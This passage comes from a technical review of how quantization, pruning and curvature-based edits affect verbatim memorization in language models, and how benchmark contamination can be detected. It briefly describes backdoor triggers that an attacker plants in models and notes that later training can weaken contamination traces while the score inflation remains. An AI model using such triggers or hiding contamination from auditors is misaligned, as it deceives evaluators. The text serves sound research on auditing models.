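| 8 bits | 73.4% | 12.48 | 97% | 98% | 1.7 |
| 4 bits (NF4) | 29.4% | 17.33 | 39% | 71% | 2.7 |
| 410 million, 32 bits | 83.4% | 8.88 | – | – | – |
| 8 bits | 81.0% | 8.98 | 97% | 99% | 2.6 |
| 4 bits (NF4) | 22.8% | 15.35 | 27% | 58% | 2.4 |
| 1 billion, 16 bits | 83.0% | 7.58 | – | – | – |
| 8 bits | 82.6% | 7.60 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 1.5 |
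| 4 bits (NF4) | 59.6% | 7.90 | 72% | 96% | 8.0 |

Rounding the weights to eight bits again changed little. At four bits, every model lost a larger share of its recitation than of its capability. A plain rounding method that Sasi wrote independently gave similar results: the largest model kept 60% of its recitation and 91% of its capability.

Sasi concludes that rounding removes memorized text selectively but does not protect private training data, since the largest model still recited most of its passages. The paper also says that the share of passages surviving rounding grows with model size, but the three values, 39%, 27% and 72%, do not rise steadily. Rounding also increased perplexity most in the 410-million-parameter model.

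### Thirty-two correct tokens in a row

Most studies of extraction count only exact matches, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out. Such a strict measure turns small errors into large ones. Suppose rounding leaves each token of a memorized passage with a 99% chance of staying correct, given that the tokens before it were correct. The chance that all 32 survive is

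$$0.99^{32}\approx 0.72$$

This is the share of recitation that the largest model kept, so a 1% error rate per token is enough to produce the whole effect.

Selectivity has the same problem. The logarithm of c is the average change in loss per token, whereas the logarithm of m adds up the damage over 32 tokens. If the error rate per token is constant, doubling the target's length doubles selectivity even if the model stays the same. With targets of four tokens, the largest model's selectivity would have been about 1 instead of 8.

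Dividing by 32 does not give a fair comparison either, because perplexity responds to any change in the probability of the correct token, while a recited token changes only when another token becomes more probable than it. A token's probability could fall from 0.99 to 0.60 and the token would still be the model's first choice.

The partial matches show that some memorized passages are considerably more fragile than others. In the 410-million-parameter model, rounding reduced the average number of correct tokens before the first mistake from about 28 to 12. If every token had carried the same small risk of error, an exact-match rate of 22.8% would imply an average of about 16. The actual average was lower, so uniform errors are not the whole explanation. Rounding must have ruined many passages near the beginning while leaving others whole.

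A suitable control would use passages that the model never trained on but continues as confidently as memorized ones. The experimenter would record the model's 32-token continuation of each passage, round the weights, and count how many continuations stay the same. If these continuations changed as often as memorized ones, memorization would not explain the fragility. Testing both kinds of text on the same model would also remove differences in training length like those that affected Springer and colleagues' results.

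Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal*, come closest to this control. They further trained existing language models on company emails plus 100 invented business emails, which were identical except for a random reference number, account number and date. They then rounded the models to four bits by several methods and recorded how often the most likely next token changed. One method, Q4_K_M, uses only the weights, while another, AWQ, first runs sample text through the model and protects the inputs with the strongest activations.

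| Position in the text | Average probability of the top token before rounding | Changed by Q4_K_M | Changed by AWQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of a planted secret | 0.71 | 48% | 78% |
| Fixed wording of the planted emails | 0.9999 | 0.3% | 0% |
| Emails not used in training | 0.55 | 17% | 30% |

These figures are per token, so passage length cannot explain them. The planted secrets changed more than twice as often as new email text, even though the model had predicted the secrets with somewhat more confidence. This is good evidence that memorized random strings can be unusually fragile.

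But the reference numbers and the fixed wording differ in more than memorization. A reference number is a string of rare tokens with no context to help predict it, and the model could recite only about 30% of the planted secrets even before rounding. The fixed wording is also memorized in the ordinary sense. It appeared more than 3,500 times in training, counting repeats, and was the most robust text in the experiment.

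Kapelinski and Kreutz also found that rounding errors tended to point toward the token being recalled. Noise of the same size with no preferred direction changed only 73% to 88% as many tokens as rounding did. A test that adds random noise might therefore disturb these memories less than rounding does.

### Pruning weights and attention heads

In *Pruning as a Defense* (2025), Gupta, Waghela and colleagues removed the smallest weights from Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. They pruned 10% to 15% of the weights in the smallest model and 35% to 45% in the largest. Then they tested how much the pruned models recited from samples of 5,000 training passages.

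In the largest model, pruning across all layers together lowered the share of passages recited from 2.2% to 1.4% and raised perplexity from 7.4 to 8.2. Pruning only the attention layers lowered recitation further, to 0.8%, but raised perplexity to 10.8. Gupta and colleagues infer that attention layers store a considerable amount of information. But recitation may have fallen further simply because pruning these layers damaged the model more, as the higher perplexity suggests.

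The size of the effect is uncertain because the results for the unpruned model are inconsistent. For the 410-million-parameter model, the detailed results give a recitation rate of about 1.5% before light pruning and 0.5% before heavier pruning, though both figures should describe the same unpruned model. Relative to these rates, light pruning removed about 73% of recitation and heavier pruning only 40%. The experiment also did not compare this with pruning weights at random.

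Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, make such a comparison for whole attention heads. They gave each head a switch and trained only the switches, penalizing each head left on and any rise in loss on a sample of Wikipedia text. They turned off the heads this procedure found unnecessary, then turned off the same number at random for comparison. The table shows recitation with 32-token prompts and targets.

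| Model | Heads turned off | Passages recited | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | None | 5,540 | 10.1 |
| | 729 selected | 473 | 9.2 |
| | 729 at random | 330 | 146.8 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | None | 20,000 | 7.6 |
| | 396 selected | 2,875 | 7.3 |
| | 396 at random | 4,326 | 18.3 |

Random pruning removed most of the recitation and also ruined the models, so a fall in recitation means little without a measure of general damage. Selected pruning removed about as much while perplexity improved slightly. (The random counts for GPT-2 XL need some caution, because the paper gives identical counts for a second experiment that turned off only 558 heads.)

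Perplexity improved on the kind of text that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro had used to choose the heads, but the memorized passages came from the models' much broader training data. Choosing heads for their value on Wikipedia could make a model worse at web pages, code and legal notices in general, and it would then also fail to recite the ones it had memorized. Measuring perplexity on ordinary passages from the training data would show whether this happened.

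The margin measures how decisively a model chooses a token. It is the difference between the scores of the top two candidates, before the model converts scores into probabilities. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, pruning cut the average margin on memorized passages from 8.79 to 3.60. On other passages from the training data, the average fell from 2.01 to 1.86.

Memorized text therefore lost far more of its margin but still had the larger margin afterward. Whether it counts as more fragile depends on whether we measure the drop or the remaining margin. The two sets of passages also started with very different margins, and a new passage with a starting margin of 8.79 might have lost just as much. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro leave a comparison with text matched for predictability to future work.

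### Recitation that relies on ordinary language ability

Random pruning may stop recitation partly because a model recites text using the same parts it uses to write text in general. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested this in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* with pairs of nearly identical models. For each pair, they continued training two copies of a Pythia checkpoint on the same data, but one copy also saw a set of new passages many times. The other copy shows what the model would have done without that repeated exposure.

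The copy trained without the passages also predicted about a quarter of the recited tokens correctly. Huang and colleagues excluded these tokens and studied the rest by transferring internal activations from the memorizing copy to the other. Some transfers made the other copy produce the next memorized token. At most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the other copy computed that layer with its own weights, which it had learned from general text. But transfers almost never produced four memorized tokens in a row, so the passage was not stored in any single place.

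Better models also memorized more. Later checkpoints recited longer stretches than earlier ones after the same number of repetitions, and natural passages were mostly easier to memorize than the same tokens in shuffled order. Memorization therefore seems to depend on general language ability, so damaging that ability should also reduce recitation. This dependence would also explain why Ghosal and colleagues could delete random strings from a model more cleanly than ordinary stories. *Reason to Rote* reports a similar dependence in models that memorized wrong answers.

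Some passages that a model recites may hardly be memorized at all. Huang and colleagues examined passages that a 6.9-billion-weight model recited even though they seemed rare in its training data. Just over half followed a template whose variable parts were already in the prompt, and others were number sequences or repeating patterns. Lists of recited passages probably contain more text of this kind, which a model could still recite after its weights are rounded because it can work the text out.

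A model may still store a passage that it fails to recite. Huang and colleagues tested models altered with other researchers' methods to suppress particular passages, trying about a thousand variants of each prompt. After neuron pruning, the original prompts recovered an average of 4 tokens. The best variant recovered an average of 14 when the prompt's start or end point was changed, and 11 when a word was replaced by a similar one. Choosing the best of so many attempts raises the averages for the variants somewhat. Even so, a test with one prompt per passage can overstate how much pruning erased.

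### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Rounding and random pruning do not target memorized text. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to find and remove only the parts of the weights that recitation uses. They removed the directions in which the loss curves least. The fragility argument seems to predict the opposite, since a memorized example is supposed to make the loss sharp.

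The contradiction disappears once we distinguish the curvature for one example from the average over many. Imagine a model that has memorized 1,000 examples. For each example, the loss has a curvature of 100 in a private direction, which matters to no other example, and a curvature of 1 in a direction that all the examples share. Averaged over the data, however, each private direction has a curvature of 100/1,000 = 0.1, while the shared direction still has a curvature of 1. Sorting directions by average curvature therefore puts the shared one at the top and the private ones at the bottom.

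The private directions are better described as diluted in the average than as largely cancelling, which is how Merullo and colleagues describe them. The curvature they estimate is never negative, so its values cannot cancel one another when averaged.

Most of the rise in loss from random noise can still come from these apparently flat directions. In the example, the shared direction contributes 1 to the trace of the Hessian and the thousand private directions together contribute 100, so the private directions account for about 99% of the expected rise in loss. If the model had memorized only one of the examples, their share would be about 9%. A noise test on the whole dataset can therefore be sensitive to widespread memorization but barely affected by a single memorized passage.

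#### Estimating the curvature

A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. For each weight matrix W, they run about 20 million tokens of text through the model and record the activations a that enter the matrix and the gradients g at its output. They then calculate two much smaller matrices:

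$$A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}],\qquad F_W\approx G\otimes A$$

A shows which inputs tend to be active together, and G shows which outputs affect the loss together. Their Kronecker product (⊗) is an estimate of the Fisher information for the whole matrix. To get the gradients, Merullo and colleagues sample the next token from the model's own predictions, so this step needs no labels.

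Each eigenvector v of A is a pattern of inputs, and each eigenvector u of G is a pattern of outputs. A pair of them defines one component of the weight matrix, uvᵀ, which reads the input pattern and writes the output pattern. The estimated curvature for the component is the product of the two eigenvalues. The edit then takes four steps:

1. Rewrite W as a sum of these components, with the coefficient uᵀWv for each pair.
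2. Sort the components from highest to lowest curvature.
3. Keep components from the top until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature.
4. Set the remaining coefficients to zero and add the components back together.

For example, if G has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which total 20. Keeping at least 60% of the curvature requires only the first component, and keeping at least 75% requires the first two.

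#### Checks on the explanation

Bernstein and colleagues tested the idea in a small image classifier, where they could compute the Fisher matrix for each layer exactly. The network had memorized random labels for 500 images of pure noise. When they kept only the 45 directions with the highest Fisher information in the first layer, the network had nearly full accuracy on real photographs but less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, keeping only the top directions did not separate accuracy on photographs from accuracy on noise, however many they kept.

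They also calculated the matrix for single images. When they removed an image's sharpest directions, the network misclassified that image more often if it was noise than if it was a photograph, as the sharpness of memorized examples would suggest. But the noise images did not each have a separate direction, since removing nine directions calculated for one of them lowered accuracy on the whole noise set from 100% to about 76%.

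Dilution explains less when the memorized images look like the others. In a second network, trained on photographs with 10% wrong labels, the mislabeled images contributed in the same proportion to the sharp and flat directions of the first layer. An edit to all layers together separated correct from memorized labels when the matrix was computed from correctly labeled images only, but the separation largely vanished when the matrix was computed from the full training data. An auditor who could not tell which examples were memorized would have to use the full data.

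### What the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues applied their edit to three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They changed two matrices in each layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, and kept 60% of the curvature. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which removes individual weights after training on a list of passages to forget. They also tried removing the smallest components of a singular value decomposition, which needs no data and ranks the parts of a matrix by how strongly they amplify their input.

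| Edit | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Low-curvature components removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

None of the methods was tuned on the quotations. The curvature edit suppressed them much better than BalancedSubnet, which mainly suppressed passages like those it was trained on. Removing small singular values worked almost as well as the curvature edit, with slightly lower perplexity. In a smaller model, with about 1 billion weights, the curvature edit did clearly better on the quotations, leaving 28% compared with 40%.

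Exact matching distorts these results less than Sasi's. The quotation targets were only eight tokens long, so a survival rate of 16.1% means each token had about an 80% chance of staying correct. Only 23.8% of the quotations survived even when Merullo and colleagues accepted continuations that were 75% similar. But perplexity also rose by a fifth, and without equally predictable new text for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the loss was specific to memorization.

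The edit did not erase every passage. Shifting the prompts raised the average length of the recited text from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed memories fully. They also used memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

Their vision transformer gives clearer evidence because its memorized labels were wrong. They trained it on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomized, then edited the first and last layers. The share of mislabeled images that received their memorized label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, while the share that received their true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images also rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had learned enough to classify most of the mislabeled images correctly, but before the edit it usually gave the memorized label instead.

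### Fragile skills and surviving passages

In the language model, the same edit damaged some skills far more than others.

| Task | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| Trivia with a source article | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Grade-school math problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
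| Arithmetic in several steps | 29.2% | 11.6% |

The edited model could still mostly reason, but it failed at calculation. In one problem, it correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, using the same words as the original model, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on university-level mathematics fell by a third, while its computer science score did not change.

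An auditor who saw only the drop in arithmetic performance might conclude that the model had memorized the test questions. Merullo and colleagues could not determine whether it had memorized sums or learned a precise procedure that depends on rarely used directions. Doshi and colleagues' arithmetic networks show that a learned rule can be robust when many neurons duplicate it. A precise procedure without such duplicates could be as fragile as memorized answers, which would contradict premise 4.

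Facts are a less clear case. A model has to store the name of a company's chief executive, but recalling it is not verbatim recitation, because the model can give the name in reply to differently worded questions. The edit had little effect on accuracy for common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on company executives fell by 78%.

Ordinary rounding has a similar but milder effect. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) rounded Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights. Rounding to 4 bits consistently lowered factual recall, and lowered it more in the smaller of the two Qwen models. Most 8-bit versions performed about as well as the originals. Recall tended to fall most for the kinds of fact that the original models already recalled imperfectly. In some cases, however, rounding improved recall.

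The opposite error, treating a robust passage as one the model did not memorize, is just as easy to make. Sasi's largest model kept 72% of its recitation at four bits, and 8-bit rounding barely affected recitation in any of these studies. In Kapelinski and Kreutz's largest model, with 7 billion weights, the unrounded version recited 30% of the planted secrets. After rounding with Q4_K_M it still recited 24%, but after AWQ only 6%. Their 1-billion model recited 26.6% before rounding, 4% after Q4_K_M and none after AWQ. The choice of rounding method alone could change an auditor's conclusion about the same model. (Whether rounding can detect leaked benchmark questions is a matter for the next section.)

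The result also depended on how far training had moved the weights. Kapelinski and Kreutz trained some models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way reproduced 28% of the secrets before rounding and none after either 4-bit method. When they raised the learning rate tenfold, the model reproduced 30% before rounding, 25% after Q4_K_M and 7% after AWQ. The two models had memorized nearly the same number of secrets, but a rounding test with Q4_K_M would have suggested that the first had memorized far more than the second.

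## Detecting benchmark contamination

Rounding a model's weights often stops it from reciting memorized passages, but the result depends heavily on the rounding method. An auditor checking a benchmark also needs to know whether seeing the test questions raised the model's score. Two proposed methods use a model's activations to detect contamination. Residual-Noise Fingerprinting measures how much rounding changes them, while shortcut neuron patching replaces some of them and measures the change in score.

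### Activations before and after rounding

In Residual-Noise Fingerprinting, which Le, Nguyen and Nguyen proposed in *RN-F* (2025), the auditor runs each input through the original 16-bit model and through a 4-bit copy. For every layer ℓ, the auditor then calculates a residual, the average absolute difference between the two sets of activations:

$$r_\ell(x)=\frac{1}{d_\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{d_\ell}\left|h_{\ell,i}(x)-\hat h_{\ell,i}(x)\right|$$

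Here d_ℓ is the number of activations in the layer, h is an activation in the original model, and ĥ is the same activation in the copy. If a layer's two activations change from 0.50 and −0.20 to 0.40 and 0.00, the residual is (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15.

The auditor first calculates residuals for 512 items known to be clean and uses them to set a cutoff with an acceptable false positive rate. An item counts as contaminated if its residual exceeds the cutoff in at least one layer. The method needs no retraining, and the extra pass added about 4% to running time.

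Le and colleagues tested the detector on a 1.2-million-weight model for tables, a 6-million-weight image generator and a 13-million-weight language model, all with data from a product catalog. Its ROC AUCs were 0.948, 0.932 and 0.943, compared with 0.83 to 0.89 for three other detectors. With 32 clean items for calibration, its average AUC was still 0.90.

These figures are high, but they don't show how well the method finds leaked test questions. Some of the contaminated inputs contained backdoor triggers, which are unusual patterns that an attacker trains a model to respond to. The triggers were a rare token, a small patch of pixels and an engine size of 999. The reported AUCs combine these inputs with memorized ones, and a trigger may be easier to detect just because it is unusual.

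Le and colleagues also duplicated the memorized items to an extreme degree. They repeated 1% of the training items 100 times, so the copies made up about half of the training examples. Their models were also tiny. The largest has about one-twelfth as many weights as the smallest language model in Sasi's rounding experiments.

#### Why the residual might rise

Le and colleagues argue that the method works because of the direction of the rounding errors. They say that errors on clean inputs go in both directions and cancel out, so the average residual is about zero. Contaminated inputs supposedly produce activations in rarely visited regions, where the errors mostly go in the same direction.

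This explanation cannot be right as stated, because the residual averages absolute values, which never cancel. If the errors are spread evenly between −q and q, the average residual is q/2, the value given in the paper's appendix. Making all the errors positive would not raise it, since errors spread evenly between 0 and q also average q/2. The residual rises only if the errors become larger. It is also unclear why an item that appeared 100 times in training should produce rarely visited activations. In Kapelinski and Kreutz's experiments, rounding affected the most heavily repeated text the least.

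The paper's theoretical guarantee assumes that contamination raises the average residual by at least Δ in at least one layer, and gives a number of clean items that is enough to detect the increase. It does not show that memorization causes such an increase, which is what an auditor needs to know.

Large residuals have a simpler possible explanation. *Technical Report* (2026), which describes another rounding method, separates the error in a layer's output into three parts. If X holds the layer's inputs, W its weights, and E_X and E_W their rounding errors, then

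$$\hat Y-Y=E_XW^{\top}+XE_W^{\top}+E_XE_W^{\top}$$

Le and colleagues' theory covers only errors from rounding activations. When the weights are rounded too, the middle term grows in proportion to the input. If an input produces activations twice as large, as an engine size of 999 could, this term adds twice as much error, whether or not the model memorized the input.

Rounding also affects some ordinary inputs much more than others. *SPEAR* (2026) reports this for every combination of model and 4-bit rounding method it tested. The average error was smaller in a 7-billion-weight model than in a 1-billion-weight one, but the variation between inputs did not shrink. A clean question could therefore have a high residual because of its wording or subject, contrary to premise 4.

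A detector can also behave differently from one model to the next. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) tested a method that puts a random passage before each question and measures how the model's uncertainty changes. On the same dataset, the method scored 0.77 for one 7-billion-weight model and 0.45 for another, where 0.5 is chance. It changes the input, not the weights, but a rounding test may vary between models too, so results from three tiny models are weak evidence that the test would work on all larger ones.

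### Replacing shortcut neurons

Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, try to remove the effect of contamination from a model's score. They suggest that a contaminated model answers benchmark questions with the help of a small set of "shortcut neurons". To find these neurons, they start from a base model and take four steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the base model on benchmark questions and another on different data.
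2. Give both copies the benchmark questions and record how much each neuron's activation differs between them at the last token of the prompt.
3. Replace the activations of groups of 512 neighboring neurons with those of the base model, and measure how each copy's accuracy changes.
4. Select the neurons whose replacement lowers the contaminated copy's accuracy most while affecting the clean copy least.

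The score for a group of neurons in the third step is

$$C=(a_{\mathrm{con}}-a'_{\mathrm{con}})+1-(a_{\mathrm{clean}}-a'_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

where a is a copy's accuracy before the replacement and a′ its accuracy afterward. If the contaminated copy falls from 80% to 50% and the clean copy from 20% to 19%, C is 0.30 + 1 − 0.01 = 1.29.

Zhu and colleagues selected 5,000 neurons, about 1.4% of those in LLaMA2-7B. To test another model fine-tuned from the same base, they run both models on the same text and copy the base model's activations for these neurons into the model under test. They generate one token, add it to the text and repeat.

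The table shows results for LLaMA2-7B on half of the test questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. The last column gives accuracy on a separate set of math problems that serves as an uncontaminated reference.

| Added training data | GSM8K before patching | After patching | Change | Reference problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 18.5% | 18.5% | – | 16.7% |
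| The test questions, once | 40.5% | 27.0% | −13.5 | 26.7% |
| The test questions, five times | 80.0% | 30.2% | −49.8 | 23.7% |
| Paraphrased test questions, five times | 46.5% | 26.8% | −19.7 | 24.7% |
| General instructions | 20.2% | 21.5% | +1.3 | 21.0% |
| Problems from MATH, another benchmark | 19.5% | 19.0% | −0.5 | 20.6% |
| GSM8K's official training problems | 35.0% | 28.5% | −6.5 | 24.6% |

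Patching greatly lowered the score of the most contaminated model and barely affected the two models with unrelated training. Some of this difference is expected, because Zhu and colleagues chose neurons whose patching lowers a contaminated model's score but has little effect on a clean one's. The results on other benchmarks are stronger evidence. Patching the same neurons lowered the score of a model contaminated with MAWPS, another set of math problems, from 83.2% to 38.5%, while the scores of models with unrelated training changed by less than two points.

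#### Contamination or practice

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. A developer may legitimately train on GSM8K's official training problems, which do not include the test questions. Patching nevertheless lowered the score by 6.5 points, and similar models based on Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B lost 4.3 and 4.6 points.

Zhu and colleagues regard this as a success because they think training on the benchmark's format gives a model an unfair advantage, which patching removes. The LLaMA-3 result fits this view well, because training on the official problems raised GSM8K accuracy by 5.2 points but accuracy on the reference problems by only 0.5. But LLaMA2 gained 7.9 points on the reference problems, so it had learned something useful beyond the benchmark, and replacing its neurons may have removed part of that.

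Patching therefore seems to remove benchmark-specific learning, including some that did not come from leaked questions. It removes much more after heavy contamination. The model trained five times on the test questions lost about 81% of its gain over the base model, compared with 39% for the model trained on the official problems. But a model trained heavily on similar problems could produce much the same result as one trained on a few leaked test questions.

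The patched score also doesn't directly measure what the model would have scored without contamination. Zhu and colleagues expect patching to return a contaminated model to roughly the base model's level, but in one case training on the test questions raised accuracy on the reference problems by 10 points, so the model's ability had changed too.

They report no significant side effects, but some scores moved by several points. Patching the model trained on general instructions raised its MAWPS score from 23.2% to 28.6%, and the model trained on GSM8K's official problems gained 5.3 points on the same benchmark. These changes are almost as large as the 6.5-point fall on GSM8K. GSM8K scores fell for all three base models, which suggests that the effect of official training data is real, but a change of this size in a single model would be weak evidence.

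Zhu and colleagues also patched 19 public models. One model's score fell from 45.2% to 21.7%, and another's fell from 66.4% to 50.1%. They suspected that these models had either trained on test questions or adapted to the benchmark's format, but they could not tell which using this method.

An auditor also needs the base model, and patching works only if that model's training data did not include the test questions. Otherwise, the activations copied from it may carry the same memorized answers. Finding the shortcut neurons took about 78 hours on three data-center processors for each base model, and the neurons differed between base models.

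Patching changes only a few chosen activations, so its success does not show that random damage to the weights would single out memorized answers.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 50 are contaminated. A test catches 80% of the contaminated questions and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. It therefore flags 40 contaminated questions and 95 clean ones, so about 70% of its flags are wrong. Such a test could still have an AUC of 0.94 if the scores for contaminated and clean questions follow bell curves of equal width.

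An auditor might still try to correct the model's score by removing every flagged question. Suppose the model answers 60% of the clean questions correctly and all the contaminated ones, for an overall score of 62%. If the wrongly flagged questions are typical of the clean ones, removing all the flagged questions lowers the score to 60.5%, close to its 60% score on the clean questions.

But a test based on fragility might wrongly flag unusual or difficult questions. If the model answers only 30% of the wrongly flagged questions correctly, removing them raises the score to 63.8%, so the correction makes the inflation worse.

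The total number of flags can also reveal contamination, though not which questions leaked. At a false positive rate of 10%, a clean benchmark would produce about 100 flags, give or take 9 or 10 by chance. This one produces 135, so if the 10% rate holds for its questions, the auditor could be fairly confident that some of them leaked. But if the rate were 13.5%, a clean benchmark would also produce about 135 flags. To measure the rate, the auditor needs clean questions that closely resemble those in the benchmark.

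### How many questions an audit needs

A test that finds no contamination may simply have used too few questions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate how many are needed. Let α be the share of questions that the model saw in training. For any score that a test assigns to a question, define its efficacy as

$$e=\frac{|\text{average for seen questions}-\text{average for clean questions}|}{\text{standard deviation for clean questions}}$$

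For an audit with a 5% false positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting contamination, the number of questions needed is about

$$m\approx\left(\frac{2.49}{\alpha e}\right)^2$$

Halving the contaminated share therefore quadruples the number of questions needed. A flag that occurs 10% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the test in the earlier example has an efficacy of (0.8 − 0.1)/0.3 = 2.33. It could detect 5% contamination with about 450 questions, even though most of its individual flags would be wrong.

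Shihab and colleagues also prove that no test can detect contamination much more often than it raises false alarms unless the product αρ√m is large enough. Here ρ measures how differently the model behaves on seen and clean questions. The limit applies whether an auditor measures rounding residuals, losses or written answers. If the model behaves the same way on both kinds of question, ρ is zero, and testing more questions won't help.

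To measure how exposure affects behavior, researchers continued training a language model with 160 million weights on data that included 200 questions, four times each. They calculated the difference between the model's loss on these questions and its loss on held-back questions, then subtracted the same difference for a model that continued training without the 200 questions. The table gives the results in standard deviations, along with the values obtained by applying the formula to them.

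| What the model saw | Difference | Questions needed if 20% are contaminated | If 5% are contaminated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 | 150 | 2,400 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 | 320 | 5,000 |
| Same words in a different order | 0.44 | 800 | 13,000 |
| Answer only | None detected | – | – |

GSM8K's test set has about 1,300 questions. If these differences applied to it, a loss-based audit would probably miss 5% contamination even if the model had seen exact copies.

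The formula also recommends too few items. Shihab and colleagues checked it in nine combinations of model and text source for which a classifier given only the text could not separate the seen items from the clean ones. In all nine, the recommended number of items gave a 1% to 74% chance of detecting contamination instead of the intended 80%. When they instead chose the number by simulating the actual test on the calibration data, the chance was 78.5% to 92% in eight combinations. The simulation produced no recommendation for the ninth.

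An auditor who reports "no evidence of contamination" should therefore also report the smallest contaminated share the audit could have detected. For Residual-Noise Fingerprinting, this would require knowing how well it detects leaked questions in models of a realistic size, which Le and colleagues' experiments do not show.

### Models with known contamination

Researchers can test detectors most directly on models they contaminated on purpose. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reproduces earlier results for models whose training data included medical questions once and commonsense questions twice. Six methods based on the model's outputs performed close to chance, with AUCs between 0.46 and 0.53. A probe of the model's activations was also close to chance, scoring 0.54 on the medical questions and 0.52 on the commonsense ones.

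Braun then designed a stricter test based on activations and applied it to a 1.4-billion-weight model with another set of questions inserted 7 or 50 times. A random half of the questions had been left out of training, so the two groups differed only in exposure. One of four comparisons, from the model with only 7 copies, seemed significant, with a p-value of 0.0075 (the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no contamination effect). After Braun accounted for uncertainty in the correction for text differences, the p-value rose to 0.0745. The test detected no contamination whether the questions were inserted 7 or 50 times.

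The text can create a false signal. Some earlier studies tested probes on WikiMIA, which compares Wikipedia passages from before and after a model's training cutoff. Braun found that a classifier with no access to the model could separate the two groups with about 86% accuracy because the groups differed in topic and vocabulary. A rounding residual could reflect the same differences if an auditor calibrated it on newer questions.

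*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) is a better test bed. The researchers trained language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into their training data at random, between 0 and 256 times each. Every main model has a twin trained the same way without the insertions. Because the questions to insert were chosen at random, they should not differ systematically from those left out.

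The table shows how well an auditor could tell which questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, were inserted and which were omitted. The results are ROC AUCs for the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in the training data | Model's loss | Best of four methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

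Detection was nearly perfect at 64 copies and close to chance at one. The loss alone was enough for the heavily repeated questions, so examining a model's activations is not necessarily more sensitive than measuring its outputs. (Braun's negative result at 50 copies came from a smaller model and different questions, so the two are not directly comparable.)

In the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, even one copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks. Contamination might therefore raise a score before an auditor can identify the questions responsible. However, when Wei and colleagues inserted the questions only during the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer had them memorized. Bordt and colleagues found a similar result.

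The effect of exposure on scores also varies greatly. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) reports that intensive contamination raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.3 to 54.7 points. In Hubble, models that had seen some of a benchmark's questions did little or no better on the rest, and on one benchmark they did worse. Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuned models, by contrast, seemed to benefit more broadly from test questions. Patching could have a different effect on a model contaminated during its original training, although Zhu and colleagues got similar results for one model that had continued pretraining on test questions.

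Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that reinforcement learning after contamination can weaken the traces that detectors use while much of the score inflation remains.

Hubble would allow a much fairer test of Residual-Noise Fingerprinting than the original experiments. An experimenter could compare the rounding residual for the same question in a contaminated model and its clean twin. If the question's wording caused a high residual, it should be high in both models. If memorization caused it, the residual should be higher in the contaminated model and increase with the number of copies of the question in the training data.

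### Finding clean questions for comparison

Outside such experiments, auditors rarely have well-matched clean questions. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three existing detectors on 25 models with up to 27 billion weights. Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct.

The three detectors failed in different ways:

- **LLM Dataset Inference** combines several weak signs of membership and compares the suspect data with clean data. On Pythia models and text from the Pile, it was right in 28 of 32 cases. It gave false alarms when the suspect and clean data differed for reasons unrelated to training.
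- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** generates artificial text to use as the clean data. It was right in only 12 of the 32 cases, probably because 2,000 documents were too few to train a good generator.
- **CoDeC** checks whether showing the model another item from the same dataset makes it less confident. It labeled everything in the Pile experiment as training data, so it was right in exactly half of the cases.

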